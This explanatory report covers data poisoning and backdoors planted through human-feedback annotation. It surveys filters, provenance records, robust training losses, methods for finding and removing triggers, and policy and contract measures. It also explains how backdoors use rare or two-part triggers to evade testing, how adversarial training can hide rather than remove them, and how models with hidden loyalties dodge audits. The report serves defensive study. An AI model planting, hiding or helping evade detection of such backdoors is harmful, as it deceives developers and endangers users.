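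A filter can fail to prevent a backdoor even if it catches nearly all the poison. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor, and consider a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker then needs about 287 million tokens to get enough through, which is still only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token pretraining set.

An annotator can't increase the volume so easily. To get 30 poisoned answers past a filter that catches 90% of them, someone who writes four answers a day would have to submit 300 over 75 working days. Each of the 270 rejected answers would also give the vendor a reason to ask who wrote it. A filter therefore protects annotated data better than web data, unless the attacker knows what will pass. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret, even from most of their own staff.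 They accept that dividing the knowledge among teams slows the work and may produce worse filters. They also suggest planting samples known to be malicious, like test questions for annotators, to check that nobody has tampered with the filters.

Between them, *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) report that some poisoned data carries labels that look correct and has passed strong filters.

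### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records show who produced each item and what has happened to it since. They are the natural defence against an intruder who edits labels after the vote. These records can include a hash, a short code computed from every character in a file, which changes if even one label changes. If the vendor computes a hash when the annotator submits the work and the developer computes it again before training, comparing the two codes will reveal any edit made in between.

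An intruder who can change the data might also replace the stored hashes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend using storage that nobody can overwrite, requiring several people to approve each change to a dataset, and logging every filter and transformation. An investigator who finds one false label can then use the log to look up the account it came from and check that account's other submissions.

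That only works if the dataset includes annotator identifiers. Two of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used had none, so they had to treat all the labels as coming from a single annotator.

None of this stops a person from entering a false label, because the hash of a false label is as valid as the hash of a true one. It also doesn't stop a vendor employee from changing the work before the vendor computes the hash. Banerjee and Aarne say developers should examine data from outside suppliers, such as Scale AI, with particular care. They say researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove that nobody has altered its data. Many of the measures they propose also slow people down, which they see as a reason companies don't adopt them.

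### Training losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer who expects some false labels to get through can change the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same known chance e of being flipped, and that e is below one half. They replace the DPO loss with

robust loss = ((1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

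Suppose a share e of the labels is flipped and the rest are honest. If A is the ordinary loss on the true label and B is the loss on its reverse, an honest label contributes ((1 − e)A − eB) / (1 − 2e) and a flipped one contributes ((1 − e)B − eA) / (1 − 2e). When these are averaged in proportion to their shares of the data, the B terms cancel and exactly A remains, so over many examples the model trains as if every label were true.

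The correction works only on average. For each label, it adds e / (1 − 2e) to the pull toward the recorded answer, whether or not the label is honest. The table shows the pull when e is 10%. It also includes conservative DPO, an earlier method that adds e times the reversed loss instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide the result.

| Recorded label | Probability the model gives it | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
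|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 73% | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| False | 27% | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| False, and already learned | 95% | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.05 |

When errors are random, there are nine honest labels, each with a pull of 0.39, for every false label with a pull of 0.86. The net pull per label is 0.27, the same as for ordinary DPO on clean data. On triggered prompts every label is false, so no honest labels cancel the extra pull. Robust DPO therefore pushes the model toward the attacker's answer harder than ordinary DPO does, and it keeps pushing after the model has learned the backdoor.

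A developer can't solve this by choosing a better value for e, because no single number describes a flip rate of 100% on triggered prompts and zero on the rest.

Conservative DPO, by contrast, starts pushing the other way once the model gives the recorded answer more than a 90% chance of being the preferred one. This keeps the attacker's answer from leading by more than about 2.2 points. That might weaken a backdoor, but the model would still prefer the attacker's answer on triggered prompts.

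Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss, robust DPO, by training GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone after randomly flipping 40% of 10,000 labels. A separate classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same score as training on clean labels. Robust DPO handled random errors best in this test, but the table suggests it would do worst against a trigger.

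Robust DPO also needs more data, in theory by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 1.6 when e is 10% and 25 when it is 40%. Nobody knows e in practice, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing several values on held-out data.

### Tests with 10% to 40% of labels flipped

In *TPO* (October 2026), Jian and Yang tested several of these losses against deliberately flipped labels. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of short texts, labeled by a reward model that favored text expressing fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, choosing either random pairs or the pairs with the largest difference in reward. Accuracy on clean test pairs fell for every method as the share of flipped labels rose.

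Robust DPO did best on random flips, the case it is designed for, even though Jian and Yang capped its assumed flip rate at 20%. When they flipped the clearest pairs, Dr.DPO was strong at low poisoning rates, and their own method, TPO, did best at higher rates. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) designed Dr.DPO, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, to handle both low-quality examples and pairs in the wrong order.

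TPO adds a penalty that grows with the model's preference for the recorded answer. Jian and Yang turned off TPO's other two parts in this test. The remaining loss is mathematically the same as conservative DPO when the model favours the recorded answer, and ordinary DPO when it doesn't. The result is therefore some evidence that limiting a model's confidence helps when an attacker picks the labels to flip.

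Jian and Yang's study is weaker evidence about backdoors. None of its attacks used a trigger, and its lowest poisoning rate was 10%, twice what Rando and Tramèr needed for a working jailbreak. Jian and Yang measured which of two texts the model preferred, not what it wrote. They also chose each method's settings using clean labels, which a developer who distrusts its vendor may not have.

### What the theory guarantees

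Theorists have studied attackers who choose which labels to flip. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows an attacker to corrupt any share ε of the data, including the labels and the descriptions of the answers. It proves limits on how far the trained model's average reward can fall below the best possible. The limit is nearly proportional to ε under the strongest assumption about the data, but proportional to ε to the power ¼ under a weaker one. In the ε to the power ¼ case, a tenfold cut in the poison reduces the limit by a factor of only 1.8.

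*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives each comparison its own hidden error and assumes most of these errors are zero. Training then fits the labels with as few nonzero errors as possible. According to the paper, deliberate errors are generally harder to handle than random flips. A trigger could be especially hard, because a network can fit 212 false labels by learning one rule about the trigger, which may be simpler than treating them as 212 separate errors.

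In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to a fixed number in total. A fixed number fits the evidence from fine-tuning better than a fixed share does. But the method needs a known upper limit on that number, and it can't collect a second label for the same item.

The 2024 guarantees on average reward are less useful against backdoors for two reasons. First, the stronger result requires good coverage, meaning that the dataset contains enough comparisons of every kind the model will have to judge, and a rare trigger breaks that condition. Second, the guarantees apply to the average over all prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a model that misbehaves whenever the trigger appears loses almost no average reward and can still meet the bound.

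## Can a backdoor be found in the finished model?

If poisoned data gets past every check, the developer can still examine the trained model before releasing it. Ordinary testing, in which testers score the model's answers to many prompts, is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A backdoored model answers normally unless the prompt contains its trigger, and the testers don't know what the trigger is. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger by chance, a test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it.

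An attacker can lower that chance further. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as American-style code together with the name of a particular company. A developer might test each trigger separately but never test them together.

Testers can't simply look for any hidden condition either, because models have a huge number of harmless ones. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a model switching to Spanish on request works much like a backdoor. They argue that defenders must know which bad behaviour they are looking for, because searching for conditional behaviour in general would produce many false alarms.

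### Searching for the trigger

A defender who knows the behaviour can try possible triggers until one produces it, but the number of possibilities makes this difficult. Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens gives roughly 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to see how far people could narrow the search. The organisers, who included Rando and Tramèr, trained five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with RLHF on Anthropic's harmlessness data and planted a different jailbreak trigger in each. They poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, to make sure the backdoors were strong.

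For each of the five models, teams had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the answers to 2,300 private test questions, giving harmful answers low scores. A team's result was the sum of its average scores on the models. Twelve teams sent valid entries.

| Entry | Method | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
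|---|---|---|---|
| No added string | – | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | Genetic algorithm | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place | Compared the five models, then tried orderings of the suspect tokens | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | Compared the five models, then searched at random among the suspect tokens | −33.4 | 91% |
| The planted triggers | – | −37.7 | 100% |

The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. The five lowest-scoring teams did much worse, but all scored above zero.

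The two best teams used the fact that all five models had started from the same base model. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often. The embeddings of a trigger's tokens should therefore have changed more in the model that contained the trigger than in the other four. The winners compared one model with each of the others, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on every list. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models. Fifty candidates can form about 300 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search to make progress.

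Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several such models. A developer is better placed than most defenders, because it could train a second version without one vendor's data and compare the two. But it would have to pay for another round of post-training for each vendor it wanted to test.

The teams had other advantages. They knew that every model contained a backdoor and what it did, and a month before the deadline the organisers told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The contest included no clean models, so nobody could raise a false alarm. The organisers' own trials still showed the risk, because random strings had about a sixth of the planted triggers' effect. On one model, the winners' string made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did but shared no tokens with it, so they had found a way to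 break the model without finding its backdoor.

A newer benchmark, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these advantages. It contains about 800 backdoored models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Gradient-based search, which edits a string step by step to make the bad behaviour more likely, found ordinary jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

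The researchers got better results with a cruder method. They added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the candidates always included the planted trigger, so these results only measure how well the method picks out a trigger that someone has already thought to try. Scanning the whole vocabulary would eventually reach any single-token trigger, but it could easily miss a trigger that is a phrase.

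False hits were common too. On Llama 3.1 8B, the planted trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median for the other tokens was 53%. On one version of Qwen3 4B, 344 other tokens ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, although poor safety training could presumably make a model just as easy to jailbreak.

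To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each string weakened the connection between the model's refusals and the weights responsible for them. Planted triggers weakened it more than most jailbreaks did. In an accompanying post, they report that a scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while gradient search never did.

The backdoors also had side effects that a routine test could detect. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points. It fell in models with a jailbreak backdoor and rose in those trained to be negative in tone. A developer would need a clean model trained in the same way to know that the score had changed.

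### Making a model reproduce its poison

Language models memorise some of their training text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The researchers used this to build a scanner that extracts possible triggers from the model itself.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this 510 times with different settings. It then picks out fragments that recur in the results, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and computes

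L = γ · (attention to the fragment) + δ · (randomness of the answer) + ζ · (likelihood of the usual answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word in the text influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the words of the question give the trigger little attention, as though the network handled the two separately. The trigger also tends to make the answer more predictable and unlike the usual one. All three terms are therefore low for a real trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest L. In the last step it checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

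The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the usual 95% upper limit). The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six other models that wrote insecure code when triggered. One of these triggers did not resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

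Triggers are imprecise, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response, and in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, a backdoor tied to one American politician also responded to the names of two others. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor with only part of the trigger. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

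The method needs access to the weights, which a developer has for its own models. Its other limits matter more for human feedback. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, whereas a universal jailbreak produces a different answer to every request. The scanner can find candidate triggers without prior knowledge of the behaviour, but its last step has to measure a specific behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws, which helps only a developer who already suspects that kind of sabotage.

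Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. An attacker who poisoned only a reward model's preference labels might leave little text for the scanner to extract, because those labels don't train the final model directly.

A trigger that isn't a fixed phrase is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test covered only unprompted writing, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that memorised text is a weak clue when the trigger depends on subject and tone.

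### Reading the network's internal state

A model's answer may look harmless while the activity inside the network is unusual. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a 2024 attempt to detect such activity in the *Sleeper Agents* models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant answers whether it is a helpful AI, once with yes and once with no. They ran both through the model and recorded the activations, the numbers that a middle layer of the network passes on. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, d:

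d = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"

To score a new prompt with activations a, they calculated a · d, which is large when a points the same way as d. This linear probe used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it scored the prompt before the model wrote anything.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that if it were given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, it would score the first higher 99.3% of the time. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method succeeded across several base models and two harmful behaviours. It found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2 model, as it should. The results of another control, which used 1,000 random directions, were more worrying. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been very prominent in these models.

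Anthropic's researchers suggest that the way they planted the backdoor may have made it so prominent, and that deception might be harder to detect in a model that became deceptive on its own. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raises a related objection, that simple probes don't generalise to deception nobody intended. This objection is weaker here because an annotator's backdoor is intentional. But the annotator contributes only a small part of a large dataset, and the model is then trained further on other people's data. A backdoor planted that way might be much fainter than one from a separate stage of training.

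Other work on internal activity gives mixed evidence. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found that some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so disabling them could leave the backdoor working. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied similar backdoors introduced during pretraining and found that they largely reused the parts of the network that normally handle French or German, so a search for a separate component could miss them.

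A probe also can't show before release that a model has no backdoor, because it scores prompts and the developer doesn't have one that contains the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, one of them with the trigger, and its staff set the probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts. They would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most one real one. That might be acceptable if each alarm only sends the model's answer to a stricter automatic check, but people could not investigate them all.

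### False alarms in the newest detectors

Three other detectors use different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines several signs of tampering to classify each model as clean, suspicious or backdoored. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs no access to the weights. It feeds a model's answers back as new prompts, so that the model might eventually produce its own trigger, and compares this with asking the same question repeatedly.

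| Detector | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, first version | All backdoored models | 2 of 6 models |
| The same, after a correction | All backdoored models | 0 of 6 models |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 models | 5 of 5 models marked suspicious, none marked backdoored |
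| *Output-to-Input Loops*, feeding answers back | 23 of 1,067 attempts | 2 of 1,185 attempts |
| The same, repeating one question | 10 of 1,200 attempts | 0 of 1,200 attempts |

The two false alarms in the weight comparison came from clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They had set the alarm threshold using models that all shared one training recipe, so a legitimate change to the recipe looked like tampering. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes solved the problem in this test, but the models were small, and developers often change their recipes. For one of the three model families, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

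The three-class detector identified every backdoor but cleared none of the clean models, so a developer would have had to investigate all eight models. These models were also a development panel, and a detector usually does better on the cases its designers worked with than on new ones.

Feeding answers back found a trigger about once in 46 attempts overall. On Llama 3.2, it found more false triggers in the clean model (two in 193 attempts) than real ones in the backdoored model (one in 190).

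### Audits for hidden objectives

Some hidden behaviour has no obvious trigger to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits relying only on a model's answers are poor at exposing a secret loyalty, especially when the auditors don't know whom the model favours.

More access to the model seems to help auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which some researchers trained models with hidden objectives and others, with differing amounts of access, tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that used sparse autoencoders could recover the objectives, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. An auditor without access to the network's internals would have had only weaker methods, such as direct questioning.

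Training data is another form of access, which outside auditors rarely have. Hughes and colleagues assume that defenders must do without it, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples after training. That assumption is sensible when the model comes from a stranger or the attacker is a dishonest employee. But a hired annotator normally can't delete anything from the developer's own copy, so a developer that keeps a searchable copy can still look for the poisoned examples there.

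### From a suspect answer to the training data

If a scan produces a likely trigger, or a user reports a strange answer, the simplest way to trace it is to search the training data for the same words. In the earlier example of 212 flipped labels in Rando and Tramèr's dataset, a filter built without knowledge of the trigger also flagged more than 11,000 unaltered labels. A search for the trigger would return only the 212 poisoned comparisons. Most of their labels would contradict a clean reward model's scores, far more than chance could explain, and annotator identifiers would show who supplied them.

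Part of a trigger may be enough to find the poisoned examples in the training data, so an imperfect scan can still be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they checked their extraction method. They matched each of 6,120 texts extracted from 12 backdoored models with the most similar example in the data used to plant the backdoor. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. In a real investigation, a developer could compare the extracted texts with all the data its vendors had delivered.

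Tracing is harder when the suspect answer shares no words with the poison. In that case, the developer can use the gradient approximation that Zhan and colleagues used for clean training, which can also estimate how much a single training example raised the probability of the suspect answer. The developer can calculate this for every example and read the highest-scoring ones. Gradients change during training, so the estimates are more reliable if the developer has saved copies of the model along the way.

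The same method works for preference labels under DPO, but it is harder to apply under PPO. An investigator would first have to find which of the model's own answers reinforced the behaviour during PPO, then which labels made the reward model score those answers highly. This would be possible only if the developer had kept the reward model, the PPO answers and the labels.

The top of the list could also include innocent people's work, since clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, as they did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The approximation measures only how much an example contributed, so it can guide an investigation but can't prove that anyone acted maliciously.

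### Removing what the search finds

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model to answer normally when the trigger is present, as Huang and colleagues did. Training on an approximate trigger is riskier. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes hid the backdoor instead of removing it, and training only on an approximate trigger might do the same. A second scan would then be less likely to find the backdoor.

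Latent adversarial training does not need a trigger. It alters the model's internal activations to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested. The targeted version still requires the developer to choose which behaviour to train against.

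Others have tried removing parts of the network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies less of it than general knowledge. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, a basic component of the network, the average success rate of their jailbreak backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another kind of layer reduced it to 7%. But the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. The theory failed for backdoors that made a model's tone negative. With 90% of the network removed, the models did no better than chance on MMLU, yet the trigger worked more often than before.

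No developer would release a model with that much damage. A developer that has traced the poison can do better by going back to a copy of the model from before the poisoned stage and repeating the training without the suspect accounts' work. This requires another training run, and it removes the backdoor only if the investigation found everyone who helped plant it.

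## What vendors, developers and governments could require

A developer can retrain a model without a saboteur's work only if it knows which examples the saboteur supplied. That depends partly on what records the vendor delivers with the data. The vendor also decides whom to hire and how to protect its systems. Developers can set conditions on all three in their contracts, and governments can control who buys a vendor or tell developers how to protect their training data. The main policy proposals focus on foreign owners and developers' own security, and do less about the people who write the labels.

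### Who may own a vendor

Rachel Hovde, policy director of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants foreign investors in American annotation companies to be required to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for national security risks. She makes the proposal in a 2025 white paper advising the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Covering every investment would require a rule change. She thinks the government could act sooner by issuing guidance that the existing rules already require a filing when a vendor's data trains models for work relevant to national security or critical infrastructure.

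She also wants officials to look at the whole market, because a single investment can seem harmless even when it is part of a foreign government's attempt to dominate the supply of one kind of training data.

Her second proposal concerns foreign vendors that sell to American developers. BIS would watch for vendors that are controlled by a foreign competitor and are gaining a prominent role, especially in data for industry, infrastructure or national security. It would then use its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains to keep developers from exposing themselves to poisoning or theft.

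Hovde doesn't want to close the market. American developers need data from many countries, and she thinks losing access to some of it, or letting a competitor dominate the world market, would be as dangerous as letting competitors in. If Indian vendors keep growing, she would prefer the United States to be a more important customer than China, so it could press them for better security.

An ownership review is the only one of these policy proposals aimed at an owner who orders staff to corrupt the data. It would not have prevented the LiteLLM compromise, because the hackers had no stake in Mercor. It also would not stop a dishonest contractor, because it covers a vendor's investors, not the tens of thousands of people the vendor hires. A state that expected CFIUS to block its purchase of a vendor could instead have someone apply to work there.

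The review would also miss some worrying owners. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI made other customers doubt Scale's neutrality, but the review would not cover it because Meta is American. Hovde also acknowledges that BIS has no authority over much of what American vendors do abroad, which would probably include most of the work at Mercor's planned office in Asia.

### Attacking the training process on purpose

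Banerjee and Aarne make four proposals, all about the companies that build the most advanced models. The first is that the American government should pay expert teams to attack these companies. They cite as precedent a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

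The new programme would have two parts, because few people are expert in both espionage and machine learning. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into data stores and training systems. Private security firms would be given access and try to plant a backdoor or make the model less capable. They would work on copies of the training system, since corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. They would have full access and know the defences in the first round, then lose some of these advantages in each later round. The developer would learn how much it must limit an attacker's access and knowledge to stop attacks reliably.

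One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more would join in the second. By the third, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to participate.

A useful addition would be a round in which the tester starts with only an annotator's account. With the developer's consent, a tester could take a job at one of its vendors and submit a few hundred harmless examples containing a marker phrase. The developer would count how many reached the training set, then train a test model on them. This would directly measure the threat from one dishonest contractor. The experiments on poisoned feedback begin with the poison already in the dataset, so they can't show how much of it would have passed a real vendor's checks. But Banerjee and Aarne's pilot would recruit AI companies, not vendors. They would also classify the results and share only anonymised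 lessons among the participants, so a vendor might never learn that its checks had failed.

### Standards and warnings

The second proposal is a set of voluntary security standards from NIST. Banerjee and Aarne define three levels by the attacker each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal hackers, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
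| 2 | Routine operations by foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

A hostile annotator has far fewer resources than even the attacker assumed in Level 1. One person could falsify 212 labels in about a week, and the vendor would be paying for the work. Level 1 is therefore the most relevant to annotation. Banerjee and Aarne would also write the Level 1 standards first, because the higher levels need more research. But the standards would apply to developers, so a vendor would have to meet them only if its customers required it by contract.

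The planned contents include records of where data came from, approval by several people for sensitive changes, and monitoring for insiders. These would help against attacks by a vendor's own staff. A more ordinary precaution, not installing new versions of outside software automatically, would help against an attack like the one on LiteLLM.

Third, Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where companies and agencies share information about attacks. It would include the leading developers, the companies that run their data centres, and agencies such as the NSA and the FBI. The White House has already called for a similar centre for critical infrastructure that uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne also want a legal exemption so that developers can discuss poisoning attacks without breaking competition law.

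Their list of members includes no annotation vendors, so Mercor would have received a warning about LiteLLM only if a member passed it on. The malicious versions were available so briefly that a warning could easily have come too late to prevent an infection. A late warning could still have helped a vendor replace stolen passwords before anyone used them to change data.

Sharing could also help against a saboteur who loses a job at one vendor and applies to another. However, a shared list of suspects could ruin an honest person's livelihood. Honest labellers disagree so often that unusual labels are poor grounds for an accusation. Anyone on the list would need a way to appeal.

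The fourth proposal is for government research agencies to hire three programme managers. One would work on detecting corrupted models and data, one on securing the systems that train models, and one on AI control, which means getting useful work from a model that may already be compromised. Control methods include monitoring a model's actions, limiting its access to information, and requiring independent models to agree before it takes an important action. These methods work the same way whether a contractor, an intruder or an owner planted the backdoor.

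Models from different companies may be less independent than they seem if the companies share a data vendor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind so that employees can check one company's AI with another's. Mercor supplies all three. A contractor who worked on projects for two of them could plant the same trigger in both models, and each might then approve the other's bad work. A buyer that relies on such checks needs to know which vendors each developer uses.

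### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025 three American agencies (the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance that covers protecting training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but parts of it apply directly to human feedback.

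The agencies recommend digital signatures for the datasets used in fine-tuning and RLHF. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the file. The original data should be signed, and anyone who later revises it should sign the new version. They also recommend a database that accepts additions but no silent changes. The developer would check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check failed, the developer would cancel the run and investigate.

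If a vendor cryptographically signed each label when an annotator submitted it, the signatures would expose an intruder who altered labels afterwards, unless the intruder had also stolen the signing key. The LiteLLM malware searched infected machines for such secrets, so a vendor should keep its signing keys on separate hardware. A dishonest contractor's labels would still carry valid signatures, but those signatures would identify the account.

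The agencies also urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset. They write for "data consumers", whom they define as technical staff using data they "did not produce or annotate", and an annotation vendor would count as a supplier. But the supplier certifies only that the data is free from known compromises, so a vendor that had never looked for poison could honestly sign.

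Two other pieces of advice are poor protection against a backdoor. The agencies recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly helped, and Clarke and colleagues found that it could even strengthen a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that a sudden, dramatic change in a model's performance is a sign of an attack, whereas gradual change probably comes from shifts in the data it receives. But a backdoored model's performance may not change until someone uses the trigger.

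In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which creates no legal duties, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count "data collection and scoring" among the new dependencies that AI adds to the software supply chain. They warn that attackers could poison RLHF because developers may collect the data from many people. The defences they describe for generative models include filtering the data and checking that web downloads haven't changed, but they accept that finding poison in a large dataset may be very difficult.

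### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Article 10 requires providers to manage data preparation properly, including annotation and labelling. Although the Act covers annotation, it places the duty on the company that provides the finished system.

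These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for changing the timetable. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

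The Omnibus also adds fines for breaching Article 25(4). In the 2024 text, this provision requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with tools, services or components, covering the information and help the provider needs to comply. An annotation vendor might count as such a supplier, but the Article refers to things used or integrated in the system, and the vendor's work goes into training. If the Article does apply to annotation vendors, providers have a legal reason to demand records from them.

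Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so most chatbots fall outside it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separately discusses general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which fall under Article 55. That article requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model must guard against data poisoning under Article 15, but it has never seen the model's training data and probably can't get it. If an annotator has poisoned that data, the company has to rely on the model's developer to catch it, and the developer in turn relies on the vendor.

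The AI Act contains a possible model for long supply chains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the rules for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Such a body may subcontract work only with the provider's agreement. It must take full responsibility for its subcontractors, publish a list of its subsidiaries, and keep records about each subcontractor for five years after the contract ends. Under similar rules for annotation, a developer would know which companies had handled its data.

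### What a developer could put in a contract

A developer could require the terms below without waiting for a law. They are inferences from the experiments and breaches described earlier, and nobody has tested them together.

| Term | Attackers it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gets a signed copy of each item as soon as the annotator submits it | Intruders and vendor staff who alter files later | False labels that annotators enter themselves |
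| Every item carries an identifier for the account that produced it | Anyone with several false labels, once an investigator finds one | Accounts under false names |
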